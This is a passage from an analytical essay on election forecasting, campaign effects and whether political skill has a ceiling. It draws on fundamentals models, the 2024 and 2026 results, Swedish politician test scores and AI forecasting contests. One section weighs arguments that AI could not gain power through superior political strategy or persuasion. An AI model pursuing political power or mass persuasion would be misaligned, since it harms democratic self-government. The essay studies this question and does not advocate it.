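Even so, fundamentals contain useful information. Grimmer and colleagues calculate that from 2008 to 2020 the average fundamentals forecast missed by 1.0 points and the average poll-based forecast by 0.9, even though the poll-based forecasts could use surveys taken the day before the vote. *Predicting elections* reports that adding a fundamentals forecast reduced the error of expert predictions by 24 per cent and of polls by 19 per cent in the four elections from 2004 to 2016. Four elections is a small sample, but the gain suggests that fundamentals contain information that polls and experts miss.

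### The defeat of governing parties in 2024

Abramowitz's 2024 forecast used Biden's net approval of −18 (the percentage approving minus the percentage disapproving), economic growth of 2.8 per cent, and the fact that the Democrats had held the White House for one term. It predicted that Kamala Harris would win the popular vote by 2.6 points and receive 281 votes in the Electoral College, the state-by-state system that decides the presidency and requires 270 votes to win. She lost the popular vote by about 1.5 points and won 226 electoral votes.

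The model predicted the wrong winner, but its margin was off by only about four points, or two points of vote share. Abramowitz had warned that the predicted lead was much smaller than the model's standard error and that a Trump victory would not be shocking.

The forecast depended heavily on whether Harris should get the bonus of almost eight points of margin that the model gives a party seeking its second term. That party's candidate is usually the sitting president, but Harris was the vice-president. Without the bonus, the model would have put her about five points behind. The actual result fell between the forecasts with and without the bonus.

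Governing parties lost ground in many other countries that year. The Financial Times found that in 2024, for the first time in almost 120 years of records, every governing party facing a national election in a developed country lost vote share. The vote share of Britain's Conservatives fell by 20 points, and they lost power. In Japan, the Liberal Democrats lost their majority in the lower house. Outside the developed countries, South Africa's African National Congress lost the majority it had held since the end of apartheid, and the party that had governed Botswana since independence lost power after 58 years.

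These parties had different leaders, ideologies and campaign teams, so a shared cause is more plausible than bad campaigning in every country. The most likely cause is the rise in prices after the pandemic. Inflation affects Abramowitz's model only through the president's approval, which may be why the model overestimated how well Harris would do when growth was healthy.

However, governing parties facing this common pressure had different results. The Democrats' share of the vote fell by three points and the Conservatives' by 20, while in Mexico the governing party's candidate won the presidency by a larger margin than her predecessor had. Local conditions, including the quality of leaders and campaigns, could explain some of these differences.

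### Forecasts of the 2026 midterms

The journal *PS: Political Science & Politics* published a special issue of 17 studies on the November 2026 midterms. *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott, 2026) announced the results in October. All 12 House forecasts had the Democrats winning, but most contributors expected the Republicans to keep the Senate narrowly. The issue's editors, Kenny and Leiter, named polarisation and redistricting as particular difficulties for forecasting in their *Introduction to Forecasting the 2026 US Midterm Elections Special Issue at PS* (2026).

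The Democrats won both chambers. Picking the winner of the House was an easy test, because the Democrats needed only a handful of seats and the president's party had lost seats in 18 of the previous 20 midterms. Predicting the size of the gain was much harder. Based on the seat changes listed by the Center for Political Studies at the University of Michigan, the president's party has lost an average of 25 seats in midterms since 1946, with a standard deviation of about 21.

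Two of the structural forecasts come from the same family of models. *Updating the Fundamentals* (Quinn, Brush and Smith, 2026) revised an equation by Michael Lewis-Beck and Tom Rice. It replaced Gallup's approval series, which ended in 2025, with an estimate based on other polls. Tien and Lewis-Beck started with approval, income growth and the timing of the president's term, then tried versions that added local conditions, candidate quality and time in office. Brookings' *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House forecasts* (2026) and FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026) also used current polling.

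| Forecast | Democratic gain in the House | Democratic gain in the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Masket, May | 46 | no forecast |
| Quinn and colleagues | about 42 | 9 |
| Tien and Lewis-Beck | 17 to 33 | 6 to 7 |
| Brookings, September | 25 to 30 | no forecast |
| FiftyPlusOne, August | about 16 (230 seats) | 4 |
| Result | 44, four races undecided | 9 |

Simple models did well here. Quinn and colleagues got the Senate exactly right and were off by about two seats in the House. FiftyPlusOne's range for the Democrats, 211 to 253 House seats, was too low. By election day it gave the Democrats a 98 per cent chance of winning the House, while other forecasters and betting markets gave them between 84 and 96 per cent (Morris, 2026, *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*).

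The Democrats' lead in the 2026 House vote also surprised forecasters. *US midterms 2026* (Fisher, 2026) quotes a Harvard and Caltech team that put the Democrats 8.8 points ahead in the polls and expected them to win about 54 per cent of the two-party vote. With more than 116 million votes counted, they led by 13.5 points, the largest margin for either party since 1974, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote* (2026). That lead implies close to 57 per cent of the two-party vote, though the count was incomplete. The pollsters may have reached too few Democrats, or voters may have moved towards the party late in the campaign.

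Before the election, however, nobody had a good way to tell which structural model to trust. Even a single model's forecast could change considerably with the date. The Center for Political Studies reports that Lewis-Beck and Tien's model forecast a Republican loss of 28 House seats in October 2025 and 49 in February 2026, after Trump's approval had fallen. By the time of the special issue, their forecast was a range of 17 to 33. The February estimate was closer to the result than the later range.

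### Few elections and many possible models

Lauderdale and Linzer (2015) argue in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?* that most fundamentals forecasts overstate how well economic and political history can predict the next presidential election. They identify several kinds of uncertainty that forecasters generally overlook.

The weights are uncertain because Abramowitz estimated three of them and a constant from 18 elections, so a single odd year can change them noticeably. He left out 2020 because output fell at an annualised rate of more than 30 per cent in the second quarter, and he thought voters would not blame the government as they normally would. This was sensible, but it shows that someone had to intervene to keep the equation from producing an absurd forecast. Masket kept 2022 in his data and notes that the estimated effect of growth would be much stronger without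 it.

The choice of equation adds uncertainty. Abramowitz uses growth in gross domestic product over one quarter, Hibbs uses disposable income over a whole term, and *The Political Economy Model* (2024) combines July approval with growth in gross national product over half a year. Five measures of the economy, four periods and three measures of popularity would make 60 possible models. With so few elections to fit, some will match past results well by luck. A researcher who picks one of these and reports its error as if no other models had been considered will overstate its accuracy. For the same reason, Abramowitz's average error of 3.0 points of margin, which comes from the elections used to fit the model, probably understates the error to expect in a new election.

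A forecaster must also convert the popular vote into electoral votes. In 2000 and 2016 the candidate with more popular votes lost, so even a perfect forecast of the national vote would not have been enough to predict the winner.

Grimmer and colleagues calculate how long it would take to find out whether a forecaster has any skill. A forecaster who picks the right presidential winner 75 per cent of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95 per cent chance of being ahead of a pundit who tosses a coin. It would take 24 years for a forecaster who is right 95 per cent of the time, and 2,236 years for one who is right 55 per cent of the time. Telling two good forecasters apart takes even longer. If the true chance of an outcome is 89 per cent, someone who always says 89 per cent would need 2,588 years to reliably build a better record than someone who always says 85 per cent.

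Counting each state as a separate test barely helps, because forecasting errors in different states tend to go the same way. If a forecaster calls N states in each of T elections, the variance of the measured accuracy is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

Here σ² is the variance of a single call, scored as right or wrong, and ρ is the correlation between calls in the same election. Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.5, the share of correct calls in one election has a variance of 0.51σ², so 50 state calls carry about as much information as two independent ones.

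This argument most weakens precise claims, such as that one model is better than another or that a candidate has a 71 per cent chance of winning rather than 60. It does less to weaken the general claim that economic conditions and a government's popularity affect its vote, because vote shares contain more information than a list of winners, and the evidence includes House elections back to 1896 and elections in many other countries. Forecasters know roughly which conditions matter, but much less about how much each one matters or how large their next error will be.

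### Room for candidates and campaigns

About two points of vote share is a reasonable estimate of the typical error in presidential forecasts, and individual models often do worse. In the equation V = F + b(sA − sB) + e, this error combines the effects of chance events, forecasters' mistakes about F, and any difference in skill.

A shift of two points in vote share from one candidate to the other changes the margin by four points. The popular-vote margin was smaller than that in five of the seven presidential elections from 2000 to 2024, so the unexplained part of the vote was large enough to decide most of them. But campaign contact probably accounts for little of that part, since Kalla and Broockman found that it converts few voters.

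Candidates may matter more. The Time for Change model makes the same prediction for the president's party whoever runs (The American Presidency Project, 2024), so its forecast did not change when Harris replaced Biden. Abramowitz notes, however, that Harris's arrival erased a consistent Republican lead in the polls. Masket reports that people often explain the Democrats' unusually small losses in 2022 by saying that Trump had recruited and endorsed many of the Republican candidates and made the election about himself. The Supreme Court's decision that year to end the constitutional right to abortion is a rival explanation, and one election is not enough to separate the two.

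State forecasts suggest a tighter limit on what the last months of a campaign can change. In *Understanding Biden's Exit and the 2024 Election*, Enns, Colner and colleagues (2024) report that their 2020 model correctly predicted every state except Georgia, using approval and economic data from more than 100 days before the election. Assuming that each state would vote as it had in 2016 would have missed only the five that changed hands, and the model got four of those right.

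Even so, the forecasting error may overstate the value of political skill, because it includes luck that no campaign could control. It may also understate that value, because the fundamentals already include some of the effects of skill. A president who governs well or explains unpopular decisions convincingly will have a higher approval rating, and in Masket's equation the extra seats count as an effect of approval. The bonus for a party seeking a second term may also include the advantages of an experienced candidate with a proven campaign team.

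## The argument that political skill has a low ceiling, even for AI

Political skill may explain part of the error in election forecasts. Several writers think this part is small and will stay small however intelligent AI becomes, because elections depend on the reactions of millions of people, which nobody can predict far ahead.

### Long plans in an unpredictable world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans reach further into the future. They expect AI to surpass people at programming, hacking and marketing, but have doubts about "three-dimensional chess", strategies too long and intricate for people to follow.

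In this argument, the value of forecasting skill depends on how far ahead the event is. Forecasts further ahead are less certain, and good ones require more skill and data. Beyond some point the system becomes unpredictable, and even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Extra ability therefore helps most at middle distances, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls the Goldilocks zone. In weather forecasting, for example, heavy computation is worthwhile for days or weeks ahead, but for a date next year the seasonal average is about as good as anything.

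Barak and Edelman use "chaotic" loosely, for systems in which small initial differences grow into large ones, but the mathematics of chaos shows why ability runs out. Suppose a forecaster's initial error δ grows exponentially at rate λ, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ. The forecast then lasts for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If a forecast's error doubles every month, halving the initial error extends the forecast by one month. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller extends it by only about ten months. If public opinion behaves like this, an AI could know far more about voters than any pollster and still be unable to predict who will win an election several years away.

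AI may also struggle to learn long-range strategy. A system that learns by trial and error, with a reward only at the end, learns little from attempts that fail partway. If every decision has a 5 per cent chance of ending the attempt, about 8 per cent of attempts get through 50 decisions and about one in 28,500 gets through 200. A party also cannot rerun an election to test a different decision, whereas the chess program AlphaZero could return to any position and try another move.

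Barak and Edelman also imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. In politics, the human candidate's staff would use AI to write advertisements and analyse polls. The fully automated campaign would be ahead only in long-range strategy, where Barak and Edelman expect additional skill to help least.

This is a convincing argument against plans that depend on predicting the distant future, but gaining power may not require such plans. Some fighter jets are so unstable that no pilot could fly them unaided. A computer keeps them in the air by making many small corrections every second, without predicting the whole flight. Similarly, a campaign that cannot predict in January what will happen in October can still respond to October's events better than its opponent does. Working America did something similar when it tested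 its canvassing and stopped visiting voters who reacted badly. Each step was short and had a measurable result, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at this kind of work.

But adaptation also has limits. Unlike the jet's computer, which gets precise readings and has controls that move the aircraft, campaigns get noisy polls and send messages that barely move voters near a general election. The Florida trial of online advertisements could easily have missed a one-point effect, so a campaign making rapid corrections on such evidence would often be reacting to chance. Some decisions also can't be reversed. A party that has nominated the wrong candidate, for example, usually has to keep them.

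### Few politicians succeed repeatedly

The AI safety researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel argues from politicians' careers that political skill has a low ceiling. He says famous politicians typically rose to power once or twice, and there are no good examples of anyone doing so repeatedly in different political environments. On this view, what people call political genius is mostly having the right personality at the right moment. Barak and Edelman make a similar point about business, using the example of Steve Jobs, who did far better at Apple than at NeXT.

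Gietelink Oldenziel finds little sign of extraordinary persuasion either. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to work. Selling takes some skill, but beyond a fairly low level of skill, salespeople succeed mostly by finding the right customers and making many attempts. According to this argument, high skill ceilings are rare and usually occur in fields with clear rules, objective measures of success and little noise, such as chess and mathematics. Politics is noisy, and people resist when they notice someone trying to manipulate them.

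The careers are weak evidence, because hardly any politician gets to try a second environment. A senator from Ohio cannot run for president of France. Even at home, the contests are few. A brilliant politician with a 70 per cent chance of winning each race would win five in a row only 17 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for someone with even chances. Most brilliant politicians would therefore have a defeat on their record even though their skill was worth a great deal. (Some people also dispute the premise and offer Lyndon Johnson as a politician of extraordinary talent.)

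Noise in election results also makes the effect of political skill hard to measure, but it does not show that skill has a low ceiling. Luck decides many individual hands of poker, yet strong players and poker programs win reliably over thousands of hands. A better version of the argument is that noise slows learning, so a politician who fights only a few elections never finds out which techniques worked. An AI that took part in thousands of contests would have less of this problem.

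### The intelligence of politicians

If intelligence were the key to political success, the most successful politicians should be exceptionally intelligent. Barak and Edelman checked this using Swedish military test scores reported in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017). Sweden tested about 90 per cent of men born between 1951 and 1980, mostly at 18, and gave them a cognitive score from 1 to 9. The middle fifth of men scored 5, and the top 4 per cent scored 9. Psychologists also interviewed those who scored 5 or more and rated their leadership potential.

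| Men in Sweden, 2011 | Average cognitive score | Average leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Unsuccessful council candidates | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Barak and Edelman report the cognitive scores correctly. Data pooled from six elections between 1991 and 2010 give slightly higher averages, 6.7 for members of parliament and 6.4 for mayors. Politicians score clearly above the average man but below doctors. Barak and Edelman reason that if fast information processing were the key to leading a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, but leaders plainly don't.

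But an occupation's average score mostly reflects who gets into it. Swedish universities admit students on their school grades, so few men with low scores become doctors. Doctors would average 7.4 even if the cleverest among them treated patients no better than the rest. Politicians don't need good grades to run for office. Suppose 1,000 people run, and 100 of them are very able. If the very able have a 30 per cent chance of winning and the others have a 10 per cent chance, the winners would be 30 very able people and 90 others. Three-quarters of the winners would be unexceptional, even though high ability triples a candidate's chances.

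Comparing politicians with one another is more informative. In Sweden, cognitive scores rise from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Parties also tend to put higher scorers nearer the top of their lists, apparently more so where elections are close. Family background explains only part of politicians' higher scores, since their lead over their own brothers is about 70 per cent of their lead over the population.

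Ability seems to help people advance in Swedish politics, but the differences are small. Members of parliament score an average of 0.9 points higher than unsuccessful council candidates, or about half a standard deviation. Mayors score slightly below members of parliament, even though Dal Bó and colleagues describe the mayor's job as more influential. Because Swedes vote mainly for party lists, the scores are better evidence of whom parties promote than of who can win over voters.

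*Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (Simonton, 2018) reviews studies in which raters read biographical extracts about 39 American presidents, with the names removed, and chose adjectives to describe them. One cluster of traits, which Simonton calls Intellectual Brilliance, includes wide interests, inventiveness, curiosity and intelligence. It had a correlation of 0.56 with experts' ratings of presidential performance, accounting for about 31 per cent of the variation. Estimates of IQ had correlations of only 0.31 to 0.34, accounting for about a tenth. The IQ estimates are fragile, though, because the original source covered eight presidents and Simonton filled in the others statistically.

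Hereditary monarchs are a useful comparison because nobody chose them for their ability. Among 342 European monarchs, rated intelligence correlated at 0.67 with rated leadership, though the raters knew whom they were judging, which probably inflated that figure. Rated intelligence correlated at 0.13 with a more objective measure, the number of notable events in a reign.

These studies suggest that intellect helps people govern, or at least raises historians' opinion of them, but they offer little evidence about whether it helps people win elections. Warren Harding had the lowest Intellectual Brilliance score of any president, yet won in 1920 by 26 points after eight years of Democratic government.

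### Too clever for the group

Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) write in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* that the brightest presidents have entered office with the narrowest victories. They quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's cynical remark that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". In 1985 Simonton turned this idea into a model in which a person's influence peaks when their intelligence is moderately above the group's average.

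Suppose intelligence in a group follows a bell curve and a leader is z standard deviations above the average. Φ(z) is the share of the group below the leader. Simonton assumed that people can follow someone up to about one standard deviation above them, and that anyone more intelligent than the leader is a potential critic. Influence is then the share who can follow minus the share who can criticise:

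Influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

Influence is greatest when the leader is about 1.2 standard deviations above the group average (z = ½ + ln 2). With a standard deviation of 16, the best IQ for a leader is 119 in a group averaging 100 and 129 in a group averaging 110. A leader three standard deviations above the group has almost no critics, but influence falls from 0.19 at the peak to 0.02 because hardly anyone can follow. Groups that care more about getting a task done than about social needs should tolerate a larger gap between leader and group.

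Antonakis and colleagues tested the model on middle managers in multinational companies. They had intelligence scores for 171 managers, whom subordinates, peers and bosses rated anonymously. For most of the effective leadership styles, ratings peaked at an IQ of about 120, close to the prediction. The evidence that ratings fall beyond the peak is weaker. If scores followed a bell curve, only about ten managers were above the level at which the study reports a clearly negative slope. The ratings also measure how colleagues saw the managers, so a brilliant manager might get better results than the ratings suggest.

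Whether the model applies to AI depends mainly on its assumption that leaders cannot simplify their message without sounding condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. Antonakis and colleagues accept that if a leader could simplify acceptably, the limit on comprehension would no longer matter. A chatbot can explain the same policy differently to each person in private, so neither kind of listener hears the version meant for the other.

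Without limits on comprehension or losses from criticism, the model reduces to Simonton's simplest version, in which influence depends on the share of people the leader surpasses. That share is 50 per cent at the average, 84 per cent one standard deviation above it, 98 per cent at two and 99.9 per cent at three. Returns still flatten, but only because this version leaves out how much a leader's ideas can keep improving once the leader has surpassed everyone.

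### Beyond the human range

None of these studies includes anyone with far more than human ability. The Swedish test gives everyone in the top 4 per cent the same score of 9, so it cannot distinguish a good student from the most gifted person in the country. IQ tests rank people against each other, and it is not obvious how they would rank a system that could read every local newspaper in a state overnight.

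Past human records are also a poor guide to where a ceiling lies. A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, paraphrases the group as arguing that people in every field hail some genius as the limit of human potential until a greater one comes along. Chess programs have now surpassed even the best human players.

Sceptics can reply that the task itself may limit what skill can achieve, as it does in noughts and crosses. If voters pay little attention and follow their party, or if chance events decide close elections, an AI would be as constrained as a human consultant. Nobody can calculate such a limit for politics, so the best available test is to compare AI with the best humans at tasks where sceptics expect both to reach the same ceiling.

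### AI forecasters in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor proposed two such tasks in 2025. One is forecasting events such as elections, where they expect trained people, especially in teams with simple automated tools, to keep up with AI. The other is persuading people to act against their own interests.

Their prediction about persuasion covers only attempts to get people to act against their own interests. People who switch parties do not usually see themselves as doing this, so the prediction could be right even if AI won a great many votes. Trials comparing AI with expert persuaders test the prediction only if they ask people to do something against their own interests.

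Forecasting is easier to check. ForecastBench, an ongoing test from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people who have unusually good forecasting records. According to Epoch AI, some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and the economy. The test scores forecasters on the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, so lower scores are better. An earlier update, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the best models 0.017 points behind superforecasters and projected that they would catch up in November 2026.

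They were early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. One of them, Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then weighs their reasoning and gives the final probability.

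Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared improving AI systems with a fixed set of human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute. But the objection is fair, because people forecasting today's questions might do better or worse than that sample suggests.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and bots answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in that summer's contest. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four professionals still scored higher than every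 bot.

In another Metaculus contest, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) cites this as a reason he changed his mind about AI. A year earlier, he had thought it could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He works with an AI forecasting company.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has therefore held so far, but barely. AI has matched trained forecasters without clearly beating them. If irreducible error limits everyone, the bots' scores should now level off near the professionals'. The change between spring and summer was too small to show whether this is happening.

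Forecasting results offer some support for a ceiling. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the ForecastBench questions on which forecasters could see the market's current probability. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 human and AI forecasters, and none had clearly beaten that probability after allowing for the number of comparisons. The market's probability may already be close to the limit of what anyone can know. But it also pools the knowledge of many traders, which makes it harder to beat than any one person's forecast.

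Some traders report beating such prices by a wide margin. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Someone betting at fair odds would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that, so luck is a plausible explanation only if very many people tried. The AI may have profited by reacting quickly to news, which would fit Barak and Edelman's view that AI is strongest over short time horizons.

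These contests cover many subjects and do not measure election forecasting separately. Grimmer and colleagues' calculations suggest that it could take decades to show that an AI is better than people at predicting presidential winners. A campaign has more use for short-term forecasts, such as which of fifty messages will work best on a particular group of voters next week. The unpredictability of distant elections does not rule out such forecasts, and the campaign can check them within days.

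## The objection that evenly matched campaigns hide the value of skill

A campaign that learns which of fifty messages works best gains little if its opponent has learned the same thing. Some political scientists therefore accept that elections are predictable and that field experiments find small effects, but don't conclude that skill is worthless. Elections may be predictable because competent campaigns cancel each other out, and experiments may find little because one more leaflet adds almost nothing to what a voter has already heard. A party that sacked its strategists and stopped campaigning might still lose many votes.

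### What accurate forecasts can and cannot rule out

In the equation V = F + b(sA − sB) + e, suppose that b is large, at two points of vote share per unit of skill, but that the gap between the two sides is typically only 0.2 units. Skill then typically changes the result by 0.4 points. If chance has a standard deviation of two points and is unrelated to skill, results will vary around the fundamentals with a standard deviation of

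√(0.4² + 2²) ≈ 2.04

A forecaster who ignored skill would have errors of 2.04 points instead of 2, a difference too small to notice. The errors would be the same if b were only 0.2 and the typical gap were two units.

A typical forecast error of about two points limits b times the gap to about two points, because skill cannot account for more than the whole error. But if the typical gap is 0.2 units, b could be as high as ten points without making the forecasts noticeably worse.

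### Swinging polls and predictable results

The best-known argument of this kind began with Gelman and King (1993), who asked in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable* how campaign events could change people's voting intentions so much and the final result so little. Johnston and Lachance call the article the "charter statement" of current thinking about campaigns.

A shorter version, Gelman and King's *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*, uses the 1988 election as its main example. Michael Dukakis once led George Bush by 17 points in the polls, but lost by eight. A forecast by the political scientist Steven Rosenstone, based on economic and political conditions and no polls, was off by 0.2 points in the national vote. Polls taken at the time of the forecast were off by an average of 2.8.

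Gelman and King analyzed more than 67,000 responses from 49 polls in 1988 and rejected several explanations for the swings in the polls. Differences in question wording hardly affected the balance between the candidates. Undecided voters were not gradually returning to their own parties either, since their share did not fall as the campaign went on. When Bush gained, he gained among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

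They settled on what they called enlightened preferences, the choices people would make if they knew enough to weigh the fundamentals, such as the candidates' ideologies and positions on major issues. In early summer most voters have no reason to learn these things, so they answer pollsters using whatever information they have. Dukakis had just finished a primary contest against Jesse Jackson, which made him look more conservative than he was, and at times more conservative than Bush. Over the following months the campaign and the news media corrected such mistakes, and the polls moved towards the forecast.

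The party conventions provide some of the evidence. Support for the Republican candidate rose after every Republican convention from 1964 to 1992 and fell after all but one of the Democratic ones. Almost nothing at a modern convention is a surprise, so voters who had thought ahead would already have allowed for it. Gelman and King also found that subgroups of Democrats and of independents became more distinct as election day approached, as one would expect if people were sorting themselves by ideology and race. A later analysis by Noah Kaplan, David Park and Gelman, described in Washington Monthly's *A Non-Random Walk Down Campaign Street* (2012), found that fundamentals predicted voters' preferences better as the 2000, 2004 and 2008 campaigns went on. But Gelman and King had no direct measure of what voters knew, and they said they could not prove their explanation.

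In Gelman and King's account, voters end up well informed because both sides have enough money and expertise to correct each other's distortions. They would expect a different result if one candidate made less effort. They would also expect fundamentals to predict poorly in primaries, in obscure races, and in races where one campaign was much stronger than the other. They knew of no modern presidential election uneven enough to test this.

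Gelman later changed his mind about poll swings. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, used repeated interviews with the same people during the 2012 race between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. Fewer than 2 per cent changed their preference in the final month, according to *Don't Believe the Bounce* (2016), and two-thirds of the apparent swings came from changes in which party's supporters were answering polls. After a bad week for Romney, Republicans were less willing to talk to pollsters. Writing for Good Authority, Gelman called this "a major change in my thinking". In the 1990s he and King had considered and dismissed a similar idea, but they had checked only whether respondents declined to name a candidate, which could not detect people who never took part in the poll.

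The revision does not refute the argument that evenly matched campaigns cancel each other out, but it removes the most visible evidence that campaigns sway many voters. If few voters were changing their preference in the autumn of 2012, the two campaigns had less influence to cancel out.

### The tug of war

John Sides and Lynn Vavreck studied the same election for their book *The Gamble* and gave the campaigns more credit. They compare the race to a tug of war where the flag on the rope hardly moves because both teams are pulling hard. In *Why Campaign "Game-Changers" Rarely Change the Game*, they report that the polling firm YouGov interviewed 45,000 people in December 2011 and most of them again after the election. About 87 per cent voted for the candidate they had preferred eleven months earlier. The other 13 per cent shifted, some from one candidate to the other and most of the rest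 from being undecided or preferring somebody else.

These shifts largely offset one another. If the 13 per cent had split 60 to 40 instead of evenly, one candidate would have gained 1.3 points of vote share, enough to decide many elections. Most of this movement probably happened before the final month, which would reconcile it with Gelman and colleagues' figure of 2 per cent.

Sides and Vavreck found that a lead in television advertising won voters over. Obama had such a lead in early summer and Romney in the closing weeks. But large leads seldom lasted, because the other side responded with more advertising of its own, and each side had about a billion dollars to spend. UCLA's *New book challenges popular understanding* reports that most of an advertisement's effect was gone within a day and all of it within five.

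Sides and Vavreck conclude that the campaigns were probably "just equally effective", not ineffective. They also criticise commentators who credit a win to a superior campaign when their only evidence of its superiority is the win itself. Their own conclusion needs the same care, since two useless campaigns would also produce a draw. The better evidence that the campaigns were effective is that voters moved when one side had more advertising.

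Sides and Vavreck's estimate of how much the 2012 campaign could change seems to have fallen as the evidence came in. In *The Hand You're Dealt* (2012), an early chapter of their book, they compare the fundamentals to cards that candidates have to play. Economic growth in the election year explains about 40 per cent of the variation in the governing party's vote from 1948 to 2008, which leaves plenty of room for other influences. They thought the campaign was "almost certain" to affect the outcome in 2012. According to UCLA's summary of the finished book, however, there were very few things Romney could have done to win.

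The Republican primaries that year were less evenly matched. The United States Studies Centre's *A rigorous academic account of the 2012 campaign*, a review of the book, describes how Rick Perry, Herman Cain and Newt Gingrich each rose on a burst of news coverage but lacked the organisation to exploit it. Rick Santorum won some contests but could not build on them. Romney, with much more money and a better organisation, beat them all. This fits the idea that campaigns matter more when one side is stronger, though they may also matter more in primaries because voters have no party label to guide them.

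### Choosing the right message

Vavreck's earlier book, *The Message Matters* (2009), looks for a difference in skill that rivals do not cancel out. She divides presidential candidates since 1952 into those whom the economy helps and those whom it hurts. Candidates helped by the economy, usually the governing party's candidate in good times or a challenger in bad times, should talk about it constantly. Those hurt by it need to shift the election to another subject. Few subjects will work, because most voters must already agree with the candidate and the opponent must be committed to the unpopular side.

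Candidates who chose the message that suited their position won more often than those who didn't. Jimmy Carter, for example, ran in 1976 as an honest outsider against a party still tainted by Watergate. In 2000 Al Gore had a strong economy but campaigned relatively little on it, and he did much worse than the fundamentals forecasts predicted.

If Vavreck is right, the choice of message can change the result by several points, and highly paid professionals sometimes choose the wrong one. But her evidence comes from little more than a dozen elections, and the right message is easier to identify once the result is known. Gore also had a reason to keep his distance from the administration's record, because Bill Clinton had been impeached.

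### When one side advertises more

Television advertising provides a larger test, because federal rules happen to expose similar voters to very different amounts of it. The rules assign nearly every American county to one television market, and campaigns buy advertising for whole markets. Fayette and Shelby, for example, are neighbouring rural counties in Illinois with similar incomes and about 22,000 people each. Fayette belongs to the St Louis market, which also covers part of Missouri, a competitive state in 2008. Stations in that market broadcast thousands of presidential advertisements in the last sixty days of the campaign, while those in Shelby's market broadcast fewer than twenty.

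Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, made thousands of such comparisons for the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. Where the average adult saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin was about half a point larger, a gain of about a quarter of a point in vote share. Nobody randomised the advertising, so something else might differ at the borders. But if the counties had differed all along, later advertising would have predicted earlier results, and it did not.

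They estimate that the two sides' advertising in 2008 changed about 2.2 million voting decisions. The average adult saw about 45 advertisements for Obama and 30 for John McCain, so most of these changes offset one another and did not show in the result. Cutting Obama's advertising to McCain's level would have reduced his lead of over nine million votes by somewhat more than half a million.

Political scientists have since applied the border comparison to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. The table shows how much a candidate's share of the two-party vote rises from having 100 more ad broadcasts than the opponent in the last two months of the campaign. The right-hand column shows the effect of going from an extreme advertising deficit to an extreme lead (from three standard deviations below the average to three above).

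| Office | Gain from a lead of 100 broadcasts, in points | Gain from extreme deficit to extreme lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| President | about 0.02 | 0.5 |
| US Senate | 0.04 to 0.06 | 1.0 |
| Governor | 0.06 to 0.09 | 1.35 |
| US House | 0.08 to 0.09 | 0.9 |
| State attorney general | 0.19 to 0.26 | 1.6 |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 | 1.5 |

By this estimate, a vote gained through television advertising costs about $365 in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a race for governor. The presidential figure is roughly twice Spenkuch and Toniatti's $170. At $365 a vote, a $10 million spending advantage in one state would gain about 27,000 votes, more than the margin in either Michigan or Wisconsin in 2016.

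Advertising probably works better in down-ballot races because voters know less about the candidates. In one set of surveys, nearly half of respondents could not place their House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative. The larger effects in these races therefore do not prove that the campaigns are less evenly matched.

The evidence is less clear on whether the advertisements convert people or change who votes. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that extra Democratic advertising raised the turnout of registered Democrats relative to registered Republicans by one or two points, which could explain most of the effect on the result. The larger set of races shows no consistent link between advertising and the parties' relative turnout. Acronym's randomised online campaign in 2020 did change relative turnout in the expected direction, but by less than a point after hundreds of advertisements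 per person, which makes Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate look doubtful.

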